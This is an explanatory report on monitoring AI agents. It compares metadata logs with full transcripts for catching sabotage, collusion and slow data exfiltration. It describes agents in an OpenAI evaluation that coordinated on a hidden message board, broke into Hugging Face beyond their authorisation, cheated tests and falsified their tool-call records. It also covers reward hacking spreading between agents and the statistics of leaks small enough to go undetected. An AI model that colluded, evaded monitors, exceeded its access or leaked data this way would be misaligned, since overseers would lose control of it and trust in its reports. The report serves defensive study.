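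The closest existing test of a coarse log involves human programmers. *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that uses only metadata about commits, the saved changes that make up a software project's history. Detection is based on the size of the change, the types of file it touches, whether the author has worked on those files before, and whether the author's history in the project seems trustworthy.

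The detector found the malicious commit in 8 of 15 projects. With so few projects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 79%. The researchers had also adjusted the detector's settings on the same 15 projects. In a separate test on 100 projects with no known malicious commits, it flagged under 5% of commits in all but one project, and under 1% in 56.

Thirteen of the 15 projects contained the same malware, which altered build files in a recognisable way, so most of this sabotage wasn't subtle. All seven missed commits came from authors the detector rated as trusted. A company's own coding agent would probably earn that rating within weeks, because it makes many commits and works on every part of the code.

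### The xz Utils backdoor

People can also miss sabotage when the content is public. xz Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. Over about two years, a contributor using the name Jia Tan did much useful work on it and gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely.

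Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, in two files that were supposedly test data. The rest was in the release packages, which anyone could download. Nobody reported it for about five weeks.

*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits, while most of the activity resembled normal development. Jia Tan wrote 17.4% of the project's 2,854 commits, or about 500, according to Nealon's *Beneath the Mask* (2025). A reviewer who opened one of those at random would have had less than a 2% chance of picking a malicious one. Even then, the reviewer might not have recognized it, because a commit can look harmless by itself and become malicious in combination with others, as security practitioners quoted in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) point out.

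Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who calls himself "not a security researcher", found the backdoor after noticing that SSH logins were using too much processing power and seeing errors from a memory-checking tool. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds after it. He first suspected one Linux distribution's copy of the software, but when he traced the slowdown and examined the code, he found that the source was the original project.

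A timing measurement thus led to the discovery of a backdoor that code reviewers had missed. The half-second delay was what the earlier section called unprovable evidence. Software slows down for many innocent reasons, so Freund needed to see the code to confirm the cause. He was also lucky that the backdoor was slow, because login times might otherwise have looked normal.

He timed the finished software, and a log of the times and sizes of Jia Tan's commits would not have contained the 0.807 seconds he measured. The equivalent for the shop would be to run the repaired code on some unusual addresses and check the output, since the length of the agent's tool calls wouldn't help.

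Researchers have since tested whether other coarse records could have exposed the backdoor. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) monitored the build process, which turns source code into a working program. They recorded which files each step opened, without looking at the contents, and flagged any test file opened during the compilation step. This rule produced exactly two warnings, for the two malicious files.

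That is an impressive result for a list of file names, and the rule works like the shop's ban on the payments database. But Pappas and Gazzillo wrote the rule after the attack. The step before compilation opens test files for legitimate reasons, so applying the rule there too would have produced dozens of false alarms.

Metadata about the contributors was less conclusive. Nealon collected public records from xz and 19 similar projects and searched for people who had merged their own changes without review fairly soon after joining. The search narrowed 1,996 contributors to Jia Tan and three others who seem to be honest. One of the three looked like a newcomer only because the records didn't link an older email address to the current account. Nealon based the search on what was already known about Jia Tan, so a different attacker might not have matched it. An overseer could reasonably use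 the result to decide whose code to read, but not to accuse anyone.

Summaries did well in a small test reported in *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini each summarised the differences between a clean version of the compiled library and the one with the backdoor. GPT-5 mini judged the change benign from its own summaries but malicious from GPT-5's. GPT-5 judged it malicious from either set, so the smaller model's summaries contained enough evidence for a better judge. However, accounts of the backdoor had been public for more than a year by then, so GPT-5 might have recognised a famous case.

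### Reasoning that is missing or incomplete

A full transcript reveals an agent's aim only if the agent writes down reasoning that bears on it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions for monitoring reasoning. One is that the reasoning exists and the model needs it for complex problems. Another is that the reasoning gives a monitor more information than the actions alone would. The paper's framework has an indicator for each condition so developers can notice when one is no longer met.

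The first of these conditions is already weakening. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, and other researchers found that it can solve complex problems without written reasoning, as Wang and colleagues recount. If an agent writes no reasoning, its transcript contains no more than an action record. An organisation that stored the full transcript could see the wrong repair at the shop, but would have little chance of telling whether it was sabotage or a mistake.

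Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping because some people suspect that Astra is a looped model. Doubling the loops from four to eight barely changed their smaller model's average score on ordinary questions, which went from 71% to 69% when the monitor read the reasoning. But when the prompt told the model not to mention the hint, its score on logic puzzles fell from 78% to 42%. A different looped model was about as easy to monitor as ordinary models of similar size, so looping doesn't by itself make reasoning useless. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) similarly found that DiffusionGemma, which also has an unusual design, wrote less reasoning than the corresponding Gemma model but was about as monitorable.

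*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its written reasoning. It distinguishes how much a model needs the reasoning from what a monitor is trying to learn from it. The shop's agent, for example, might need several paragraphs of reasoning to find the comma bug and still write nothing about why it kept three parts instead of four.

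Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for reasoning that revealed reward hacking, the model kept hacking but eventually stopped revealing it in its reasoning. An overseer who relies on a model's reasoning therefore has good reason to ask the developer whether training ever penalised the content of that reasoning.

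Even a complete transcript can be ambiguous. In an invented session from the training data of Storf and colleagues, an agent running a safety test on two AI models finds 58 duplicates among the 1,250 questions and removes them, always keeping the easier version. In its reasoning, the agent describes this as a matter of data quality. A monitor could read every word and reasonably conclude that the agent had tidied the data with a debatable rule. The researchers can call it sabotage because they had a model write the session to a plan that called for it.

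An overseer without that plan can still check the result. Rerunning the safety test with the harder versions would show whether the agent's rule had made the models look safer than they were, and entering a four-part address would expose the wrong repair at the shop. Neither check requires seeing the agent's reasoning, but the first is possible only if someone has kept the original questions.

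## Collusion between agents

The shop might add a reviewer agent to catch wrong repairs. The reviewer reads each code change and either comments on it or approves it. This helps only if the reviewer judges the work independently. If it colludes with the author agent to get untested code past the developer, both agents vouch for a change that neither has checked.

Collusion is coordination against the overseer's interest. Agents coordinate when each one's actions depend on what it expects the other to do, whether they exchange messages or rely on a signal that both understand. The overseer often wants agents to coordinate. For example, the shop may have told the author to mark spelling corrections and the reviewer to approve them without close review, which is authorised cooperation.

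Agents can also behave alike without coordinating. Two copies of the same model had the same training, so they will tend to find the same changes too simple to test or discuss. The shop could fix that by using a different model as the reviewer. A reviewer may also imitate past reviews, and start approving changes without comment because the project's history is full of such approvals. Either kind of behavior can leave the same log entries as collusion.

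### The same totals with and without collusion

Suppose that over 1,000 changes, the author skips a test in 100 and the reviewer approves without comment in 100. If the two habits are unrelated, the reviewer should silently approve about a tenth of the changes with skipped tests, or about 10. If the agents collude, the reviewer could silently approve all 100.

| | Unrelated habits | Full collusion |
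|---|---|---|
| Test skipped, approved without comment | 10 | 100 |
| Test skipped, reviewer commented | 90 | 0 |
| Test run, approved without comment | 90 | 0 |
| Test run, reviewer commented | 810 | 900 |
| **Author's total of skipped tests** | 100 | 100 |
| **Reviewer's total of silent approvals** | 100 | 100 |

A log that counts each agent's actions separately contains only the last two rows. Those totals can't reveal collusion, because they would be the same for any overlap from 0 to 100.

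The shop can recover the overlap without any of the code by storing the same change number with both agents' labels. If the agents' habits were unrelated, the overlap would be between 5 and 15 about 19 times out of 20, so an overlap of 100 could not be a coincidence.

Occasional collusion is hard to detect. If the agents colluded on only 5 of the 1,000 changes and otherwise kept to their usual rates, the expected overlap would be 14, which is within the normal range. With 50 collusive changes out of 10,000, the expected overlap would be about 141, compared with 100, give or take 18, by chance. The shop would then have good reason to think that something connects the two habits, but it wouldn't know which 50 of the 141 changes were collusive.

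The monitor also couldn't establish that the connection is collusion. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 changes are easy, and each agent independently skips its step in half of those and never in the others. The agents' totals are again 100 each. Even without collusion, the expected overlap is 200 × ½ × ½ = 50, five times what chance predicts for unrelated habits.

If the log had a reliable label for easy changes, the shop could look at those changes alone and find that an overlap of 50 among 200 is exactly what independent agents would produce. The metadata includes the size of a change, but size isn't a reliable label, because the wrong repair to the address code was one character long. Someone has to read a change to find out whether it needed a test.

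More detailed records answer more of the shop's questions:

| What the shop keeps | What it learns | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for the whole team | 100 skipped tests and 100 silent approvals | Which agent did what, and whether the two coincided |
| Labels for each agent, not linked by change | Which agent skipped tests and which approved silently | Whether the two coincided |
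| Labels linked by change | The overlap | Whether easy changes or shared training explain it |
| Who contacted whom, and when | Whether the agents were in touch before those changes | What they were in touch about |
| Content of the messages | Any agreement they wrote down | Whether they also relied on unwritten signals |

The record of contacts helps little here, because an author and a reviewer have to communicate to do their jobs. It would be much more useful for agents that should have no contact, since a single message between them would break a rule.

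### Price quotes on NASDAQ

Economists have long had the same difficulty with cartels, because they can see the members' prices but rarely their agreements. In the early 1990s, dealers on the American stock market NASDAQ quoted most prices in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded stocks and found that for 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞).

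This was profitable for the dealers, who earn the spread, which is the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell a stock. Without odd eighths, the gap between the best buying and selling prices on the market can't be smaller than 25 cents. Christie and Schultz found that trading activity and other known influences on spreads could not account for the pattern.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began quoting prices in odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple stock on the next trading day. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft switched together.

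The speed of the change is evidence against the idea that high costs had kept spreads wide, because the cost of dealing in Microsoft shares presumably didn't halve overnight. It is weaker evidence that the dealers had an agreement, because dealers who had read the same newspaper and feared the same investigation might have switched on the same day without speaking to each other.

Other economists found innocent explanations. In *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, Godek (1996) attributed the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whether or not it offers the best price. This gives dealers less incentive to quote better prices than their rivals. Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, showed that competition on such a market need not push spreads down to dealers' costs, but also that dealers could avoid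 odd eighths as a way to coordinate. The quotes were therefore consistent with both collusion and an innocent explanation.

The authorities did learn from the quotes where to look. According to Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), publicity about the finding led the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Justice to investigate. Investigators obtained recordings of traders' telephone calls, and in some of them traders pressed others to keep to the quoting convention. The Department of Justice sued 24 dealer firms in 1996. The firms settled without admitting wrongdoing and agreed to record and listen to a sample of their traders' calls.

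The shop can replace the reviewer because of the overlap alone, without meeting a court's standard of proof, and probably should if replacement is easy. But the shop can't tell from the overlap whether the author is also untrustworthy, or whether the new reviewer will approve the same changes for the same innocent reason.

### The message board in OpenAI's evaluation

The largest known case of unauthorised coordination between AI agents took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, and each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 later took part in an attack on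 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

The board was in an internal store of software packages that the agents had permission to use. A log of destinations would therefore have shown each agent contacting the store and no agent contacting another. To work out which agents were communicating, an overseer would have had to match what one agent wrote to the store with what others read from it.

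Only coarse records raised alarms. On 27 June, before the attack, a security tool detected a scan of OpenAI's internal network. According to OpenAI, the staff who investigated traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents took the store down, and investigators then found an unauthorised administrator account. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents had set up a new board by the next day.

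The metadata had worked as a detector and led staff to the message board, but a scan and an overloaded server don't look like a conspiracy. The leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the board existed or what the agents' messages to each other meant. The first message on the old board dated from 12 May.

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems by correlating security signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Three days later, unusual calls to OpenAI's identity systems set off another alert there. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones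 it had already replaced.

OpenAI now runs monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and testing. It estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Staff can also receive a warning and decide to let the agents carry on, as they did after the June alert.

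### Establishing the agents' motive

Hugging Face had an unusually good record of the attacker's actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, for which it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs. Hugging Face inferred from these actions that "the agent" was trying to cheat on a test by stealing the solutions.

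It was right about the cheating. But METR, which also had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many were convinced that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no solution to steal. They had also worked out how to produce answers the test would accept, but didn't just submit them, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was not running any such check, and a record of actions can't easily reveal a motive that rests on a false belief like this one.

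METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

| Interest expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The scorer, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had several motives. The model classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of agents, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. So the transcripts narrowed the disagreement without ending it. They leave little doubt that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

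The incident also had a common cause of the kind that could fool the shop. The test had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent given one of them was likely to look for a way to cheat, and that search led many agents separately to the same place. An overseer could have noticed this pattern from labels linked by task, without reading the content.

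Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances so that others could learn from the result. One hesitated to give up its remaining budget, but after another agent urged it to honour its commitment, it concluded that it should. Impossible tasks don't explain these sacrifices, and similar agents working separately on similar problems would have no reason to make them. In the action record, though, a sacrifice may look like an agent making a mistake and crashing.

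The agents' reasoning also helped METR distinguish imitation from independent invention. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later another agent did the same, and its reasoning suggests that it came up with the idea itself because the main list was too crowded. A later agent looked at an existing mailbox and noted in its reasoning that it was adopting the new convention. The second and third agents would both appear to have copied an earlier one if METR had seen only the times and the agents' names.

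All this required a great deal of content. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and METR used roughly $400,000 in free credits to have models read them over six days. Those models made mistakes, including overlooking a large part of the data for one chart, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They could trace almost any message to its author only after OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen because they mentioned the board.

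Even the transcripts weren't fully reliable. In about 7% of them, agents had tampered with the record of some tool calls, so the recorded command or result was not the real one. METR found only small and obvious tests of this, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. An overseer needs at least one copy of the record that agents cannot alter, such as a log kept by a service the agents contact.

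### Cheating that spreads by example

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. They may therefore have needed little persuading, in which case the high rate is weaker evidence that agents strongly influence each other.

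Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Some agents worked alone, while others could open a file with their teammates' earlier code. This code was usually labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't.

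When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where an accepted cheat was visible to it.

The agents did not need an agreement to cheat. When Vaid added a chat message in which the cheater recommended its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message. The example in the shared file was enough, so someone searching the messages for a plot would have found nothing. A chat warning from an honest agent cut the number to 18.

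The label "accepted" encouraged copying, and agents often cited it in their reasoning as a sign that the method was allowed. It would also have misled an overseer who kept only the labels. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the log would have listed cheats as successes and honest work as failures, and the spread of cheating would have looked like improving performance.

Catching the cheats didn't fully stop other agents from copying them either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) still cheated. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a second problem with no cheat in view, compared with 32% of those that had not. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

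Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A count of each agent's cheats would have shown that cheating was growing, but only a record of whose work each agent could see showed how it spread. That kind of record has a limit for the shop's two agents, because colluding agents also read each other's work.

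Vaid could identify the cause because the experiments changed one thing at a time. They don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work, because all of them used programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. But the same method should work for the shop. It could send a randomly chosen half of its 1,000 changes to a different reviewer, preferably a person or an unrelated model, and pick the reviewer only after the author has finished.

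Suppose the overlap had been 100, and the author again skips 50 tests in each half. If those changes were simply easy, both reviewers should approve nearly all 50 of theirs without comment. If the author and its usual reviewer were colluding, the overlap should stay near 50 in that reviewer's half but be only about 5 in the other, assuming the new reviewer approves a tenth of changes without comment. The shop could see this result from linked labels alone, although the new reviewer would have to read the code.

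## Slow exfiltration of data

A slow leak of data stands out only when an overseer adds it up, just as the overlap between the shop's two agents became suspicious only when someone counted it over hundreds of changes.

Exfiltration means moving data somewhere its owner doesn't allow. Copying all of the shop's data at once might create far more traffic than a normal day does. If the same data leaves over many months, each day's traffic can look normal even though the total does not.

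Suppose the shop's agents send an average of 50 GB a day to outside services, mostly backups and product photos. The daily figure has a standard deviation of 5 GB, so about two thirds of days fall between 45 and 55 GB. One agent then starts sending 0.5 GB a day of supplier files to a server that shouldn't have them. On any single day, the leak is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for anyone to notice.

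Over *n* days the leak adds up to 0.5*n* GB. Random daily variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total grows more slowly, to 5√*n* GB. The leak therefore equals 0.1√*n* standard deviations. It reaches three, a common alarm threshold, after 900 days, when 450 GB has leaked. Even then the alarm has only a 50% chance of going off, because random variation pushes the total below the threshold half the time.

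Now suppose the log has a separate total for each destination, and traffic to that server normally varies by 0.1 GB a day. The same leak is then five standard deviations above normal on the first day. The last column of the table is the total variation, which is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate.

| Record | Days of leak | Leaked so far | Standard deviations | Largest possible gap |
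|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outbound traffic | 30 | 15 GB | 0.55 | 22 points |
| All outbound traffic | 365 | 183 GB | 1.9 | 66 points |
| All outbound traffic | 900 | 450 GB | 3 | 87 points |
| Traffic to that server | 1 | 0.5 GB | 5 | 99 points |

Each extra destination in the finer log is another chance of a false alarm. With 200 destinations and a threshold of three standard deviations, random variation alone would trigger a false alarm about every four days. At four standard deviations, it would trigger one about every five months, and the shop would still have an 84% chance of catching this leak on the first day.

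Splitting traffic by destination helps so much here because the server normally receives little of it. The split would help far less if the data went to a busy backup provider that accounts for most of the variation. If the server had never appeared in the log before, its first entry would be suspicious whatever its size. But the standard OpenTelemetry fields for a tool call include neither size nor destination, so an organization that relies on them would also need a network log.

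### Baselines and history

The 900-day figure holds only if the shop knows exactly what normal traffic is. In practice the shop has to estimate this from past records, and the estimate has some error. With *m* clean days and *n* days of leak, the difference between the two daily averages has a standard deviation of 5√(1/*m* + 1/*n*) GB. If the shop has one year of clean records, the expected difference caused by the leak can never exceed 1.9 standard deviations, however long the leak lasts. Reaching three would take more than 900 clean days, and a leak that began before the records did would already be part of the baseline.

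The calculation also assumes that each day's traffic is independent of the previous day's, but busy days tend to follow busy days. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further day, the 900 days become 2,700. Half a gigabyte is 1% of the shop's traffic, so a 1% increase in customers would look exactly like the leak. Dividing the traffic by the number of orders would make it easier to tell the two apart.

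Long histories take little storage if they contain only totals. Daily totals for 200 destinations, each recorded as a date, a destination and a size, take up about 1.5 MB a year and reveal little about any customer. An organisation that deletes transcripts after 30 days has no good reason to delete these totals at the same time.

### Cumulative-sum tests

The shop doesn't know when a leak will start. If it compared the running total with a fixed three-deviation threshold every day, random variation would eventually cause a false alarm. A few quiet months before the leak could also hide its start.

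In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test for this situation, now called the cumulative-sum or CUSUM test. Each day, the shop takes its traffic *x*, subtracts the usual 50 GB, and subtracts a further 0.25 GB, which is half the leak it wants to detect. It adds the result to a running score *S*, and resets the score to zero whenever it would become negative:

*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − 50 − 0.25)

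Without the leak, the score tends to drift down by 0.25 GB a day, so it stays fairly low. With the leak, it drifts up by 0.25 GB a day until it crosses a threshold and raises an alarm. The shop has to store only one number from one day to the next.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for how such a test performs when it watches continuously. Let μ be the leak in standard deviations per day (0.1 here) and *h* the threshold, where one unit of *h* corresponds to 50 GB on the shop's score. Then

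average time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(e^*h* − *h* − 1)

average delay before detection = (2/μ²)(e^(−*h*) + *h* − 1)

For the shop's total traffic, these give:

| Average time between false alarms | Average delay | Leaked by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 56 days | 28 GB |
| 1,000 days | 243 days | 121 GB |
| 10,000 days | 605 days | 303 GB |

Most of the reduction in delay from 900 days to 243 comes from accepting weaker evidence. Over 243 days with no leak, the test with the shorter delay has roughly a one in five chance of a false alarm.

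No other test of the same daily totals would do much better. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that Page's test is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the field. Moustakides later proved that the test has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given false alarm rate, according to *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026). Both proofs assume that the readings are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. An overseer who finds 243 days too long therefore needs a different record, such as totals by destination.

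A CUSUM test will still raise a false alarm eventually. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr built a test that limits the chance of ever raising one (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). They studied compromised servers that could leak a language model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, in ordinary-looking responses. To check a server, the owner reruns its prompts on a trusted machine and compares the responses. Uncompromised hardware also produces differences, in 41% to 87% of harmless responses depending on the model, so a single difference doesn't prove that the server is leaking weights.

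The monitor starts with an evidence score of 1. It raises the score after a response with a suspicious difference, lowers it after one without, and sounds an alarm at 200. If harmless traffic continues to resemble the calibration traffic, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. In tests on four models, the monitor caught the simpler of two attacks every time, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. An earlier rule that judged each token separately missed all of these leaks and raised alarms on all the harmless traffic. But when the attacker knew more about the server, the monitor missed several of the slower leaks for the full 250 responses.

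### The square-root law

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) analyzes a radio sender trying to hide its transmissions from a warden who listens through noise. Over *n* uses of the channel, the sender can transmit on the order of √*n* bits while keeping the warden's error rates close to those of guessing. If it tries to send more, then as *n* grows, either the warden becomes almost certain to detect the transmission or the receiver can't reliably read the message.

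The proof starts from total variation, which is at most √(*K*/2), where *K* is the relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Relative entropy adds up over independent readings, and for a weak signal it grows with the square of the signal's strength. For the shop's traffic it is δ²/2 per day, where δ is the daily leak in standard deviations. After *n* days, then,

TV ≤ (δ/2)√*n*

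To keep this limit from rising as *n* grows, δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*. The total leaked, which is *n* times the daily leak, then grows only with √*n*, so twice as much data can leak in four times as many days at the same risk of detection. A leak of any constant size eventually becomes detectable, but the total amount that can escape has no upper bound.

Ramtin and colleagues found the same pattern for CUSUM tests. The most that can leak before an alarm, on average, grows with the square root of the time between false alarms. At one false alarm per 1,000 days, their formulas limit the shop's average loss to about 121 GB for a leak at any constant rate. The shop could halve this limit by accepting four times as many false alarms or by finding a record with half the random variation. For the quiet server, with a variation of 0.1 GB, the limit is 2.4 GB. These limits assume that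 the overseer watches continuously and finds the leak once the alarm goes off. Finding it is hard if the only clue is that total traffic has been slightly high for months.

The law also depends on Bash and colleagues' assumptions of Gaussian noise, independent readings, and a secret that the sender and receiver share in advance. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extends the law to channels with a limited set of symbols, provided that no mixture of signals looks the same as silence. Where such a mixture exists, a leak can be completely undetectable, with no evidence building up over time. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) also describes a model in which a sender can stay hidden while transmitting at a constant rate.

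Unlike radio noise, much of the shop's "noise" has causes that the shop could look up, such as a sale or a new batch of photos. Each cause it accounts for lowers the standard deviation and so reduces the amount of data that can leave unnoticed.

### Flow records and inspection of content

Network security teams have worked with this kind of metadata for decades. A flow record gives the addresses at both ends of one connection, the times, and the numbers of packets and bytes, but not the data itself. The alternative is to inspect the content of each packet.

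*Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) finds that flow records need less processing and raise fewer privacy concerns, but contain too little information for some precise rules, which can increase false positives. They may also arrive only after a connection has closed. According to *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026), content inspection is often ineffective on encrypted traffic if the observer can't decrypt it.

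Encryption leaves some details of traffic visible, such as the opening exchange of a connection and the lookup of a server's name. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) presents a system that writes detection rules from recorded traffic. The system used such details to write rules for 34 of 40 fully encrypted samples where the reference rule relied on matching content. That count doesn't show how many of the rules would work well.

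The clearest recent error rates come from *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026). I2P hides who is communicating with whom. The paper's system recognised 99.7% of I2P traffic from flow features alone, with a false positive rate of 0.006%. Telling exfiltration from web browsing within I2P was much harder. The better of two models caught 2,339 of 2,519 exfiltration flows (93%), but also flagged 12.6% of the browsing.

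About two thirds of the I2P traffic in that test was exfiltration, so 94% of the flags were correct. If only 1% had been exfiltration, the same error rates would have made only 7% of the flags correct. If an agent has no reason to use I2P, the shop could block the network altogether instead of trying to identify which traffic is exfiltration.

How much a monitor catches also depends on its detection method. *Evasion-Resilient Detection of DNS-over-HTTPS Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested four detectors on an image file sent out through encrypted name lookups. In the setting designed to be stealthiest, two models based on decision trees each flagged 253 of 255 flows, while logistic regression, a simpler method, flagged 18. Three of the faster settings produced only one flow each, so the perfect scores in those settings mean little. Detection rates also don't measure false alarms.

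*FSNIC* (2026) compared detectors on the same data and found that combining features over eight consecutive packets caught far more attacks than judging each packet separately, with slightly more false positives. This supports keeping linked records, but the study didn't compare them with reading the content. Older studies don't settle that comparison either. *An Identity and Interaction Based Network Forensic Analysis* (2025) lists a packet-based exfiltration detector that caught 90% with under 1% false positives and a flow-based malware detector that caught 90% with 0.1%, but these results can't be compared directly because the detectors looked for different things in different data.

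For agents, where a monitor looks can matter more than how much detail it gets. *Silent Egress* (2026) shows that an agent can leak data through tool calls while its written answers contain no sign of the leak. A monitor that reads only the answers would miss it, although the network log records the connection. The log may not help if the connection goes to a service the agent is supposed to use. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that in such cases the question is whether the agent should have read or sent the data at all. An overseer has an advantage over a network guard here, because the agent's action record can store outgoing data before it is encrypted.

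### A single password

A 16-character password takes up about 16 bytes, which is about one six-millionth of a standard deviation even for the quiet server. No measure of volume can detect this, and adding up the volume over more days doesn't help because the password has to be sent only once.

The overseer might still notice an unusual destination, but otherwise something has to examine the content. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tested monitors on 50 artificial conversations in which an agent gave away a credential a little at a time. Checking each response separately caught 0% to 12% of them. A monitor that estimated how much each response revealed about the secret, and added up the estimates, caught 90% with no false blocks. With only 50 conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%.

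The monitor uses the same calculation as for traffic, but counts bits of the secret instead of gigabytes. It needs the secret and the text of every response, so it can't work from event metadata. It missed conversations in which the leak came early and the session ended before the score reached the limit. Starting a new session also resets the score unless the system links sessions. The monitor covered only the agent's written responses, although agents often use credentials in the arguments of tool calls.

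The shop could also plant bait, as Dragos did in its prompts. If an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and a thief takes one at random, the chance of catching the theft is *k*/(*m* + *k*) times the chance of noticing a stolen fake. With one real password, four fakes and a 99% chance of noticing, the chance of catching the theft is 79%. The calculation fails if the thief can tell which password is real. But if the alarm goes off when someone tries to log in with a fake, nobody has to read the agent's transcripts.

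### Caps on outbound data

A cap on outbound data limits the loss from a leak even when a detector misses it. If the data takes up *A* gigabytes and at most *C* gigabytes can leave per day, removing all of it takes at least *A*/*C* days. A cap also limits fast leaks, which could otherwise finish before the next daily reading.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary limits of this kind on the secure systems that store its models' weights. Weights are very large, so they take longer to steal under such limits. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before detection would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limits, so that they hold even if other defences fail. It also suggests moving systems that need a lot of data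 inside the protected area, so that the cap on data crossing the boundary can be lower.

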